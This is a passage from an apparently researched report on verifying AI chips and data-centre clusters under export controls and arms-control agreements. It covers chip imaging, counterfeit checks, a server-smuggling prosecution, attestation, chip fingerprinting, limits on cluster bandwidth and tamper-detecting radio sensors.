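They found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Dust and debris caused 161 of those false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* says a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip, and suggests that a clean room and a microscope built for chips would help.

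Six replacements per chip are too few to establish a detection rate. Finding three out of six at 28 nm is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The decline at 28 nm, the smallest process tested, is still worrying because current accelerators use much finer ones.

Scale is an even bigger problem. One microscope, taking 36 hours to image just under 1 mm², would need about three and a half years to cover an H100 die, even if 28 nm image quality were good enough. If the die had a billion logic cells, a round figure for illustration, the 28 nm false-alarm rate would produce about 245,000 alarms. People would have to review them or find a way to rule most of them out automatically. The lowest layers are also the most expensive to image. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that the contact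 layer, just above the transistors, costs 16 times as much to image well as a metal layer.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reexamined the same images to see whether better microscopes would solve the problem. They averaged the positions of the vertical contacts in each type of cell over up to 50 examples to remove noise, then compared every pair of cells with the same width but different functions. On the original test, their method missed none of the changes and gave fewer false alarms for three of the four chips.

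However, Dorschel and colleagues also found cells that look the same but have different functions. The 28 nm library contained five pairs with identical contact patterns, and the 90 and 40 nm libraries had one each. In most of these pairs, the two cells perform opposite operations. The 2023 test used random changes, so it provided little evidence about an adversary who knows which cells look alike. A sharper image of the same features would not distinguish the cells in such a pair. More elaborate microscopy that also shows the doping might separate some pairs, but they expect it to be costly over a whole die. They recommend that chip designers avoid the look-alike cells, which their method can identify.

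Having to destroy a chip to inspect it is less of an obstacle if the alteration affects every unit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that even a state could not plausibly edit thousands of chips one at a time, and that the more serious threat is a change at the design, packaging or foundry stage that spreads through an entire production run. Dismantling one accelerator, worth tens of thousands of dollars, could then provide evidence about all the others from that run, though not about a single unit that someone altered afterwards.

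### Comparing a part with a known-good one

Most of these images are of little use without something to compare them with. The electronics industry has a standard procedure for this because brokers sometimes sell counterfeit parts. SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016) applies when a buyer decides to use parts that can't be traced to the original manufacturer. According to ERAI's *How AS6171 Improves Identification of Suspect Counterfeit Parts* (2017), the standard defines five levels of risk, each with its own sequence of tests.

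Under SAE International's *AS6171/5 Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Radiological Test Methods*, an inspector uses X-rays to check that the package and die are consistent with an exemplar, a part known to be genuine. If no exemplar is available, the inspector compares the suspect parts, treated as a uniform batch, with one another and with the available technical data. Another part of the standard, *AS6171/3 Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by X-Ray Fluorescence Test Methods*, covers a test that uses X-rays to make a sample give off radiation characteristic of the elements in it. According to the standard, this test is generally for loose parts or parts already taken off a board. That would make it awkward to use on accelerators in service.

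An arms inspector could follow the same steps. The inspector would image a reference accelerator from a trusted source, then image a sample from the hall with the same instrument under the same conditions. Software would align the pictures and mark the differences. The weak point is the source of the reference. If the inspected party supplies it, a match shows only that the party's accelerators are alike. If the inspector buys it on the open market, somebody must still show that it came from the manufacturer unaltered.

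Comparing the parts in a batch with each other doesn't fill this gap. It is good at finding a part that differs from the rest, such as an older chip among newer ones, but it can't detect a change made to the whole production run, because all the parts would still match. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats that kind of change as the most serious threat. Using the design file, as Puschner and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but the file has to come from the designer, and accelerator companies guard such files closely.

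Legitimate variation causes the opposite error, where an inspector flags a genuine product. Huang used acid to dissolve the plastic on a set of 2-gigabyte memory cards, ostensibly the same product from the same brand, and found that the chips inside varied greatly. He suspected that some came from unauthorised production runs, but a manufacturer can also change suppliers or correct a fault without changing the label. An accelerator's memory stacks can come from more than one company, so an inspector with a single reference would flag every unit with another company's memory. A collection covering each revision and supplier would be a better reference, along with the manufacturer's records of which combinations it shipped. Relying on those records again means trusting the manufacturer, whose government may be a party to the agreement.

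*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the possible attacks on chips from design through to manufacture and finds that no single countermeasure gives sufficient protection. It proposes several layers of checks, with the strictest for chips where a successful attack would do most harm, and verification by neutral bodies. The physics in this section supports this conclusion, because the quick methods can't resolve circuits and those that resolve them cover about a square millimetre in a day or two at best.

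For AI hardware, this suggests using infrared photographs or CT on a sample of accelerators and dismantling very few. It is unclear how much confidence a teardown would provide. MIRI's inspection proposal includes destructive teardowns as a deterrent, but its author says the case for them rests on intuition, and does not know whether a teardown favours the inspector or the party hiding something.

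### The methods compared on four jobs

The table assumes that the inspector has access and, except for counting in a closed box, a trustworthy reference.

| Method | Count accelerators in a closed box | Recognise the model | Find an added component | Find altered circuitry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo X-ray scanner | Counts heat sinks, best from above; can't confirm the chips | Type of server at most | Large objects only | No |
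| Radiography and CT | Yes for a small box; a whole server needs an accelerator source | Often, from package and memory; not H100 from H800 | Yes, on boards and in packages | No, except large features |
| Acoustic microscopy | No | May help by identifying working memory | Extra layers or gaps in a package | No |
| Near-infrared imaging | No | Chip generation, from the floor plan; not H100 from H800 | Only on the die itself | Changes of several micrometres or more |
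| Synchrotron X-rays | No | Possible, but far slower than infrared | Impractical except on the die | Yes, in areas tens of micrometres wide |
| Delayering and electron microscopy | No | Chip design, but destroys the unit | Only on the die itself | Yes, over about 1 mm² in older processes; misses look-alike cells |
| Terahertz imaging | No, metal cases block it | Perhaps, by counting working memory stacks | In plastic packages or above the first copper sheet | No |

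## How can an inspector know that a chip is the one declared?

To confirm an entry in a register, an inspector has to establish that the hardware is the declared model, that it works, and that it is the individual unit in the entry. An image can show that a server contains parts of the right shape, but a broken accelerator has the same shape as a working one, and two working accelerators of the same model look alike. Individual identity matters when an owner has more than one site. An owner who has secretly sold 1,000 of 2,000 servers could show the remaining 1,000 at one site, then move them and show them again at another, and every server would pass a test of model and function.

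### Dummy servers in an American smuggling case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer with conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia accelerators to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors allege it then had servers repacked in unmarked boxes and shipped to China.

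Prosecutors also allege that the defendants staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical replicas, to deceive Super Micro's own compliance team, placing some in a rented warehouse for a company audit in August 2025. Some of the same dummies were allegedly used again for a Commerce Department inspection. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates that staging to December 2025. Before the inspection, prosecutors say, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun and another broker unpacked the dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and put them back in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the two doing this.

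Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The plea admits the offences but not necessarily every detail in the indictment. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, and The Indian Express both attribute the account of the dummies to the indictment. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, pleaded not guilty in April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave his trial date as 2 November 2026. The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, had not appeared in court by October. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

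If the allegations are accurate, an inspector could have exposed the substitution by trying to switch on any one of the dummies, because it wouldn't have started, however good its labels were. The test is less convenient in a warehouse than in a data hall, because a large server needs several high-capacity power connections, but an inspector could bring a generator or take one server to a place with a suitable supply. If only some of the servers were dummies, the inspector would need to test a random sample.

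### What each step of a visit adds

Suppose an inspector brings a list of serial numbers from the manufacturer to the hall with the 5,000 declared H100s from the earlier example. The table shows which of three substitutions each step of the visit could reveal.

| Step | Non-working replica | Weaker model | Working unit of the right model that isn't the registered one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the labels | No | Only if nobody changed the labels | No |
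| Match printed serial numbers | Only if the numbers are wrong | Only if the numbers are wrong | Only if the numbers are wrong |
| Open a sample | If parts are missing or look wrong | Often | Only if numbers inside don't match |
| Query the chip | Yes | Yes, if the reply is trustworthy | Yes, if the reply is trustworthy |
| Run a timed workload | Yes | Yes | No |
| Record a fingerprint | Yes | Yes | Probably, but nobody has shown it at scale |

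Reading labels takes seconds per server and catches honest mistakes, such as a delivery to the wrong hall. But a false label can disguise genuine hardware or make a dummy look real. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* describes a separate case in which prosecutors charged Fanyue Gong with hiring workers to replace Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". An undercover agent watched workers relabelling chips in a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day. The charge against Gong was still unproven when the article was published.

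An inspector can compare the serial numbers in a hall with the manufacturer's record, which the owner didn't write. This can reveal a number that the manufacturer never issued, or one that appears in two halls on the same day. However, the number on the outside of a server is on a sticker, which someone could move to another server. The accelerator modules inside have their own printed numbers, and the accelerators also store numbers electronically, so the inspector can check whether they all agree with the manufacturer's record. Technicians replace failed modules, so a mismatch doesn't prove cheating, and the register has to include repairs.

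An inspector can open a server to see whether the chassis is empty or modules are missing. The inspector can also remove the heat sink, read the markings on the package, and take an infrared photograph of the silicon to check its generation. These checks don't show that the module works, because a replica built from scrapped accelerators would also have the right parts in the right places.

### Querying a chip and timing its work

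A running server can report the model, serial number and memory size of each accelerator, but the owner controls the software that handles an ordinary query and could alter it to give false answers. Attestation avoids this weakness by having the chip sign a random number from the inspector with a secret key stored inside the chip. The inspector then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. The random number is new each time, so the owner can't reuse an old reply.

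The signature shows that some device holds the key, but that device may not be the one in front of the inspector. The server could forward the question over the network to a genuine accelerator in another building. The inspector can largely rule this out by unplugging the server's network cables and connecting a laptop directly to it.

The owner might also extract the key, which could let another device impersonate the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia's confidential-computing system, which provides this attestation, is not designed to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. Such an attack needs specialised laboratory equipment, so it is a more realistic concern with a state than with a smuggler.

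A timed workload tests what the hardware can do without relying on what it reports. The inspector could supply a random number from which the accelerator must generate two square matrices with n rows each and multiply them. The multiplication takes about 2n³ operations, or 8.8 × 10¹² for n = 16,384. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so 10,000 such products would take it at least 89 seconds. Its predecessor, the A100, peaks at 312 trillion and would need at least 282 seconds. Even at 70% of its peak speed, an H100 would finish in about 127 seconds, less than half the A100's minimum.

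The inspector doesn't need an accelerator to check the answers. If the server claims that C is the product of matrices A and B, the inspector picks a random list of numbers x and tests whether:

A × (B × x) = C × x

If C is correct, the two sides agree apart from small rounding errors; otherwise they almost certainly disagree. The check takes about 6n² operations, over 5,000 times fewer than the multiplication, so a laptop can verify a few products chosen at random during the run.

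Timed tests can also separate some products that images can't, such as the H100 and the H800. Nvidia rates the H800's links to other accelerators at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100, so a large transfer between two H800s would take more than twice as long as one between two H100s. Similarly, a test that fills 120 gigabytes of memory would fit on an H200, which has 141, but not on an H100, which has 80.

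These tests establish only a chip's minimum speed, because a faster chip can imitate a slower one by waiting. This matters little for export controls, where an owner who has diverted hardware wants to exaggerate what remains. Under a cap on computing power, however, an owner has an incentive to present powerful accelerators as weaker ones.

Rounding errors might help identify a chip's model. Computers round after each arithmetic step, and different chip models round slightly differently over a long calculation. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) combines these differences with a timed challenge that makes the processor read through its memory at full speed. A much faster chip might still have time to imitate an older model's rounding in software. The method also can't distinguish individual units, and by design the work can run on another processor of the same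 model. That is acceptable for checking that the declared type of computing was available, but it wouldn't reveal whether the same 1,000 servers had been shown in two halls.

### Recognising an individual accelerator

No two chips are exactly alike, because manufacturing leaves small random differences between their transistors. A circuit that turns these differences into an identifier is called a physical unclonable function, or PUF. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes two common types. One records whether memory cells start as 0 or 1 when the power comes on, and the other compares the frequencies of small oscillating circuits.

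To use such a fingerprint, someone first measures the chip and stores the result, a step called enrolment. An inspector later repeats the measurement and compares the two results, which are rarely identical because temperature, supply voltage and ageing can flip some bits. The inspector therefore has to decide how large a difference to accept. A false match occurs when a different chip passes, and a false rejection when the genuine chip fails.

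For example, suppose a fingerprint has 128 independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Two unrelated chips then differ in 64 bits on average. Suppose too that, after years of use and in a hotter room, each of the genuine chip's bits has a 15% chance of differing from its value at enrolment, so about 19 change. If the inspector accepts up to 32 differences, an unrelated chip passes less than once in 100 million comparisons, and the genuine one fails about once in 1,000. In a hall of 5,000 genuine chips, the inspector would wrongly reject about five. With a limit of 24 differences, the inspector would wrongly reject around 500.

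In real chips, some bits take one value more often than the other or depend on neighbouring bits, so false matches are more common than this calculation suggests. Choosing stable, distinctive bits at enrolment and using a longer fingerprint both help.

Reading a PUF directly requires support from the chip's designer. Tee and Happel instead fingerprint Nvidia H200s with ordinary software, which could also run on accelerators already in use. Their program makes an accelerator's many small processors compete to increment a shared counter. In each round, a processor waits for a set delay, then reads and increments the counter. The value it reads shows its place in the queue. The order varies from one accelerator to another, so the values from many rounds form a fingerprint. A starting number, or seed, determines the delays, and a new seed produces a different fingerprint, so the owner cannot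 replay a stored one.

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s from a cloud provider and ran the program ten times on each with each of two seeds, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds. For each accelerator and seed, they treated eight runs as enrolment and two as later checks, and combined the results over the possible ways of dividing the runs. They measured the distance between two fingerprints, a and b, by adding up the differences between their values:

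D = Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

They then matched each later run to the accelerator with the closest enrolled fingerprint. This identified the right accelerator 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval: 97.3% to 99.5%). Taking the better match from two later runs was correct every time (interval: 98.5% to 100%).

These figures measure how often the program picked the right accelerator from a list of 24. Tee and Happel don't report separate false-match and false-rejection rates. Their procedure always names the closest enrolled accelerator, so it would misidentify any accelerator that wasn't enrolled. An inspector would need to set a maximum distance for a match, and would have to measure both error rates to choose it.

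The sample is also small. Even the perfect result is compatible with an error rate of 1.5%, or 75 mistakes among 5,000 accelerators. The true number could be higher, because each accelerator has many more others it could be mistaken for in a list of 5,000 than in a list of 24. Tee and Happel expect larger collections to need more measurements per accelerator.

They also haven't tested whether the fingerprints survive transport, a power cycle, ageing or changes in temperature. They developed the program by trial and error, without a detailed understanding of the chip's internal workings, so these effects are hard to predict. They suggest enrolling each accelerator under several conditions or correcting for known changes, but either would require data they don't yet have.

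Some evidence suggests that another kind of fingerprint is stable in the short term. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, measured how long each of the 142 processors in an Nvidia L40 took to fetch data from a shared memory cache. The time ranged from 222 to 339 clock cycles, depending on which processor made the request and which part of the cache held the data. A second L40 had almost the same average but a different pattern, and software told the two apart every time. The patterns had barely changed after an hour at full load.

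An hour of testing gives little evidence about years of ageing, and two L40s are too few to show how often a pair would look alike. Some of the difference between them may come from which processors Nvidia switched off in each chip, and other chips could have the same ones switched off. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) also finds a stable timing fingerprint under heavy load, but it compares two different products and acknowledges that this doesn't show that chips of the same model can be told apart.

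Fingerprints also have to resist an owner who tries to calculate the right answer without the original chip. Tee and Happel say confirming this would probably take several rounds of testing by people trying to defeat the system. They suggest developing many fingerprinting programs so that an owner can't prepare for all of them.

The timing of enrolment also affects what a later match can show. If the factory enrols each accelerator before sale, a match links the unit to the factory's record. If the accelerators have already been sold, an inspector could enrol them at the first visit. A later match would then show that the same units were still there, but not that they were the units the manufacturer originally shipped.

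### What export inspectors do now

The US Bureau of Industry and Security checks exported goods without relying on any of these fingerprints. It carries out some end-use checks before it grants a licence and others after the goods arrive. For the later checks, called post-shipment verifications, specialists use shipping records, licences and intelligence to choose a shipment. An export control officer then visits the customer to confirm that the goods are there and being used as intended.

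The check has three possible ratings. "Favorable" means the customer is complying, "unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, for example because the customer refused access. An unfavorable or unverified result should lead to a watch-list entry or an investigation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment. Export control officers stationed abroad did about 88% of the checks. Axios (2025) reported that the Bureau wanted to increase the number of these officers from 12 to 30, while a House bill reproduced by Congress.wiki puts the number at 11 for 2025. With 11 or 12 officers, each would have done about 140 checks that year, or nearly three a week, often in several countries. The Bureau's 2027 budget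 request, as Mondaq describes it, includes 40 more officers abroad.

Other government staff do some of the remaining checks. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, reviewed firearms exports and found that without guidance the Bureau had no reasonable assurance that these staff were qualified and impartial. Checking accelerators would require different expertise, but the same problem could arise if an inspector doesn't know how to start a server or interpret its responses.

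Physical checks on exports are rare even in the places of greatest concern. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found 642 post-shipment verifications for about 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, or about one for every 14,600 exports. The Bureau had left 99 of the 642 open in its records, and 23 of those 99 had never taken place. Managers learned of this only through the audit.

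These totals cover all kinds of goods, so they don't show how often officers inspect accelerators. An AI server is more likely to attract attention than most exports. The audit also doesn't cover Southeast Asia, where the alleged dummy servers were. Still, the figures support the point in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls depend on being able to verify who uses a chip after sale, and for what, but don't provide a way to do so.

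More visits would help only if the officers tested the hardware. A site can get a favourable rating by showing the right number of boxes with the right labels, unless the officer also has to see a sample of the hardware running. A short functional test would probably catch more dummies than a second visit to repeat the count, and it needs no new technology.

### Inspection by video

In a remote inspection, an auditor on a live call directs someone carrying a camera at the site. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describes this as less resource-intensive than a visit but easier to stage or manipulate, including with AI-generated video. She considers on-site inspections effective, but costly enough that they best suit high-risk exports. The exporter or an independent auditor could carry out either kind of inspection, although the United States does not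 yet have an accreditation system for such auditors. The auditor's independence matters. Digitimes reports that one defendant in the Super Micro case allegedly worked with a "friendly" auditor to avoid scrutiny of the data centres that were supposed to hold the servers.

A staged inspection shows real objects that aren't what they seem, so even an authentic video of a dummy server would mislead. Synthetic video, by contrast, can show a server or a hall that doesn't exist. A live auditor can make prepared footage less useful by choosing a rack at random and asking for an unexpected action, such as opening a lid or turning the camera towards a door. This gives less protection if software can alter the picture during the call, and the auditor can't step around the camera to look.

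Video is therefore more convincing when the auditor combines it with a test of the hardware. The auditor could send a random number and check the accelerator's signed reply, or compare a new fingerprint with the enrolled one. Faking the video doesn't give the operator the genuine chip's secret key. But the reply alone doesn't show that it came from the server on camera. An auditor might ask the operator to disconnect that server and see whether the replies stop, but the operator could make them stop by disconnecting a different machine out of view. An inspector in the room can connect to the server personally, without relying on the camera.

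Avellar suggests using cheaper remote checks routinely and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Timed replies could be the first check once accelerators are running, but she notes that they reveal little during shipping and storage. Inspectors would therefore still need to visit warehoused servers, and unpack and switch on at least a few of them.

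## How can the wiring and arrangement of a cluster be checked and kept unchanged?

An inspector who confirms that a hall holds 5,000 genuine H100s still doesn't know what they can do together. The same chips can train one large model or serve users in small separate groups, depending mostly on how they are linked. Wiring is also easier to change than the chips themselves, since a technician can move a cable in a minute. Checking the wiring therefore achieves little unless something keeps it unchanged until the next visit.

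### Why the links matter so much

Developers commonly train a model on many accelerators by dividing them into groups that each hold a full copy of the model. Each group works through its own share of the training text. After every batch, the groups average their gradients, the numbers that determine how much to adjust each of the model's parameters. There are as many gradients as parameters, so each group must send and receive roughly as much data as the model contains. A group that only serves users exchanges little more than text with the outside.

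Scher and Thiergart compare the bandwidth needed for training and for serving users, using Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Most of its training used groups of 128 H100s, called pods. At 16 bits per gradient, a pod has to send about 810 GB per batch and receive as much. A batch took 6.2 seconds, which gives 131 GB per second in each direction. They estimate that a pod serving users reads up to 40,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 KB per second, about 1.5 million times less.

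Better training methods would close much of this gap. In experiments with models of up to about a billion parameters, groups trained for a hundred steps or more between exchanges and lost little quality. Another method compressed the gradients more than a hundredfold. Scher and Thiergart multiply the two savings to get the rate to prevent, 13.1 MB per second, or about 105 megabits per second (Mb/s). They consider this rough because the two results come from different kinds of training. They suggest a limit of 1 Mb/s between pods, compared with 400,000 Mb/s or more inside them. Text could still pass, but even training that used both methods would be about 100 times slower.

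A cheater could also give each pod a few layers of one very deep model, so that the pods exchange intermediate results instead of gradients. With 128 pods, the limit on communication between pods would allow training on about 12 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression, compared with 2.6 million per second in Llama's training.

At 1 Mb/s, however, loading Llama into a pod would take 75 days. The proposal therefore includes a physical switch that occasionally allows full speed, for example once every 48 hours. A model would then load in about 16 seconds at 400 Gb/s. But those 16 seconds carry 37 times as much data as the slow link carries in 48 hours, and the data could be a training update. Allowing only incoming traffic while the fast setting is on would help, because a pod that trains with others must also send its own updates out.

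The limit restricts training less when most of the work is generating text. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Pods could produce those attempts under the limit and collect new parameters when the fast link opens. The limit would also stop pods from producing images or video at any useful rate.

Newer hardware also makes it harder to set a bandwidth limit that allows a pod to serve users but prevents distributed training. MIRI draws its boundary around a pod of eight Nvidia Blackwell racks and expects that serving users from it could take several gigabits per second. That is over a thousand times the limit of 1 Mb/s and well above the 105 Mb/s at which distributed training might work. Bigger pods would have to exchange updates faster to train together, but probably not fast enough for training to need comfortably more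 bandwidth than serving users.

If speed can't distinguish the two uses, an inspector needs evidence about the content of the traffic. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes splitting the light in each external fibre and sending a copy to a device that computes hashes, short codes from which nobody can practically recover the data. The inspector keeps the hashes and can later demand the data behind a random sample of them. A secure system inside the facility would check that data. This works only if no traffic bypasses the monitored fibres, so someone still has to verify the wiring.

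### Ports, cables, switches and transceivers

The hall of 5,000 H100s would form 39 pods of 16 servers each, with one server left over. Each DGX H100 has eight 400 Gb/s ports for traffic between servers. These ports share four sockets, so an inspector who counted sockets would find only half the links. The table lists what the inspector would have to check. An optical transceiver is the module at the end of a fibre that turns electrical signals into light and back.

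| Part | What the inspector checks | What a visual check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ports | Each port on a server, including storage and management ports, has its declared cable or a sealed plug | An extra port or a radio inside the case |
| Cables | Both ends are in the same pod, except on the slow link | A cable that can carry more than its label states |
| Switches | Which ports are in use and where each one leads | Software settings that join or separate ports |
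| Optical transceivers | The model and rated speed at both ends of a fibre | A higher real speed, or additional wavelengths |

A count of accelerators that is 99% accurate may be good enough for many purposes, but a wiring check has to be much more accurate, because one missed 400 Gb/s cable between two pods could carry 400,000 times the permitted traffic. Even an ordinary 1 Gb/s management port has nearly ten times the bandwidth that Scher and Thiergart estimate distributed training would need. However, joining all 39 pods would take at least 38 undeclared links, so a random check would have more chances to find one.

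Pods could also be linked by hidden radios instead of cables. Scher and Thiergart note that about 500 Mb/s, similar to the speed of a 5G phone connection, could be enough for a distributed training run. They suggest putting a metal enclosure around each pod to block radio signals.

Switches are hard to verify because their software can change which ports communicate without anyone moving a cable. Inspectors therefore need the switch settings as well as a map of the cables to tell which of the possible connections are active. Scher and Thiergart avoid relying on the settings by using a mechanical switch to limit communication, since a camera can see the switch's position.

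MIRI suggests that the inspecting side install its own transceivers at the edge of the pod. These would convert incoming light to an electrical signal and send it out again as new light, so anything hidden in an extra wavelength would be lost. A pod that only serves users would need a handful of these transceivers, while one that takes part in a large declared training run would need hundreds.

### Tracing cables and measuring fibres

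The simplest way to check a cable is to follow it from end to end. This is hard to do by eye in a full cable tray, so technicians shine red light into one end of a fibre and look for it at the other, or unplug a cable and see which port loses its signal. Checking the 5,000 links between servers would take about 167 hours at two minutes each. The switches can produce a map of their neighbours in seconds, but the owner controls the software that reports it. An inspector could treat that map as the owner's declaration and trace a sample of cables to test it. The 5,000 copper cables inside a GB200 rack come as a factory-built assembly, which is easier to compare with a reference than to trace.

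Optical reflectometry measures a fibre from one end. The instrument sends a short pulse of light and records faint reflections from the glass and stronger ones from connectors and breaks. As with terahertz pulses, the delay of a reflection gives its distance. In glass, each 10 nanoseconds of delay corresponds to about 1 metre of fibre. If the owner declares a 20 m fibre to a switch in the same row and the reflection from the far end arrives after 1,500 nanoseconds, the fibre is about 150 m long and probably leads somewhere else. Finer instruments also record a pattern of reflections from random variations in the glass, which can show whether a fibre is the one measured on the last visit.

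The measurement stops at the next transceiver, because the light ends there. It can't show what equipment the transceiver serves, and a fibre of the right length may still lead to the wrong switch. The inspector also usually has to unplug the fibre, which interrupts the owner's work.

Both methods work when the equipment is switched off, which is their main advantage over the heat and power measurements below. However, an unused fibre between two pods may be a spare or a link that the owner plans to use after the inspector leaves, and no measurement can show which. An agreement could avoid this problem by prohibiting spare cables between pods and requiring sealed plugs in unused ports.

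### Heat and electricity inside the hall

A thermal camera in the hall can distinguish single servers, which no satellite image can. A DGX H100 running at its full 10.2 kW warms the air passing through it by about 17 °C at a flow of half a cubic metre per second. A high-speed transceiver dissipates roughly 10 watts or more, so a thermal image of a switch can also show which ports contain a powered module. The image can't show where the fibre leads or whether it is carrying data.

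Most of the heat from a liquid-cooled rack leaves in the coolant, so measuring the coolant's flow and temperature rise shows the rack's heat output better than measuring the rack from the outside. If 2.4 litres of water per second flow through a rack and warm by 10 °C, they carry away about 100 kW.

A power meter gives a more exact total and can record it continuously. Four DGX H100s in a rack should draw at most about 41 kW, so a reading of 60 kW would show that other equipment is drawing power. The method is weaker for a whole hall, because the 625 servers draw about 6.4 MW at full load and a 1% error is 64 kW, enough to hide six extra servers with 48 accelerators.

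The timing of power use may indicate how the accelerators work together. In synchronised training, they all compute and then wait for one another at the same time, so their power use rises and falls together every few seconds. If the meters on two pods showed matching dips for hours, an inspector would have reason to suspect that the pods were linked. Matching slow changes over a day are much weaker evidence, since separate pods that serve the same customers get busy at the same hours.

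Earlier researchers have identified workloads from such signals, but Scher and Thiergart point out that nobody in those tests was trying to deceive the software. They suppose, for example, that training uses 40% of an accelerator's capacity on average and serving users uses 20%. An owner who slowed training to match would need twice as long to finish, which a determined state might accept. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors get temporary access to the owner's code, record the power and network signals of known workloads, and later flag anything that doesn't match. This would narrow the range of signals an owner could imitate, but it would expose valuable secrets during the recording.

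Baker and colleagues instead want to use power meters to estimate how much computing a cluster did and compare that estimate with the work the owner declares. The open problems they list include predicting the power signature of a given workload and designing tamper-proof enclosures for the servers.

Heat and power measurements can't distinguish a spare server that is switched off from an empty case or a dummy, because none of them uses power or gives off heat. A permanent meter works better than a single visit because it would record when someone switched the server on.

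### Radio fingerprints of a server

Another approach is to verify the arrangement by hand once and then detect any later change. A transmitter inside a metal case sends out radio waves, which bounce off the walls, boards and cables before they reach a receiver. The many copies that arrive have travelled different distances, so they reinforce one another at some frequencies and partly cancel at others. The resulting pattern of signal strength across frequencies is a fingerprint of everything inside the case.

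Moving an object changes the length of the paths that touch it. If a path changes by ΔL, the wave on it shifts by:

φ = 360° × ΔL / λ

When a surface moves by 1 mm, the path of a radio wave reflecting off it changes by up to 2 mm. This shifts the wave's phase by up to 7° at 3 GHz (a wavelength of 10 cm) and up to 22° at 9 GHz (3.3 cm), or by more if the wave reflects off the surface several times. These wavelengths are far too long to form an image of a cable, but the receiver can still detect that something moved. It can't identify what moved or show that the original arrangement was correct.

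Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, put two antennas in a working Dell server and measured the signal at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz. A robot lowered metal needles through holes in the lid to imitate someone trying to probe a circuit. For each frequency, they compared the signal strength a with its value b in a reference measurement, and averaged the result:

D = average of (a − b)² / (a² + b²)

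Dividing by the total strength keeps the strongest frequencies from dominating. In an empty metal box, the system could detect a 0.1 mm thick needle once it was 16 mm inside.

The running server was harder to monitor because starting the fans changed the fingerprint sharply, and the processors' temperature swung by more than 20 °C as the researchers varied the load. They therefore first took 300 readings under random loads and discarded the 30% of frequencies that varied most. Over the following ten days, the robot repeatedly inserted a 1 mm needle to a depth of 40 mm at 117 positions. With the alarm threshold set just high enough to avoid false alarms, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 positions. A version built from radio chips that cost less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108.

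The absence of false alarms is weak evidence that none will occur in future, because the researchers chose the threshold to fit the measurements they had already taken. Each reading combines ten measurements and takes about 2.5 seconds. If all 625 servers in the example hall took readings continuously, they would make 21.6 million a day, and a false-alarm rate of one in a million would produce about 22 false alarms a day. Requiring several suspicious readings in a row before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms from brief disturbances, but not from slow drift.

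The 117 positions also exclude a region that the antennas covered poorly, and Staat and colleagues expect the underside of the main circuit board to be another blind spot. Added network cards and moved cables are larger than a needle and should be easier to detect, but the ten-day test covered only needles. The researchers also did not test the effects of humidity, shocks and vibration during transit. An accelerator server has stronger fans and a different interior, so researchers would need to measure its detection rate and threshold separately.

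Transmitting across a 7 GHz band may also break radio regulations or interfere with other equipment. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, tested a much narrower band in a desktop computer. With the full 7 GHz, their system detected a 0.3 mm needle at all 250 positions. With 20 MHz, it missed the needle at 77% of them, since each position affects different frequencies. They then added a panel of 64 small reflectors that changes how waves bounce around the case. At the same frequency, 50 random settings of the panel gave miss rates from 36% to 70%, so a well-chosen setting recovers some of the lost sensitivity. Changing the settings unpredictably also makes it harder for someone with a copy of the computer to predict the right signal.

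### Radio fingerprints of a room

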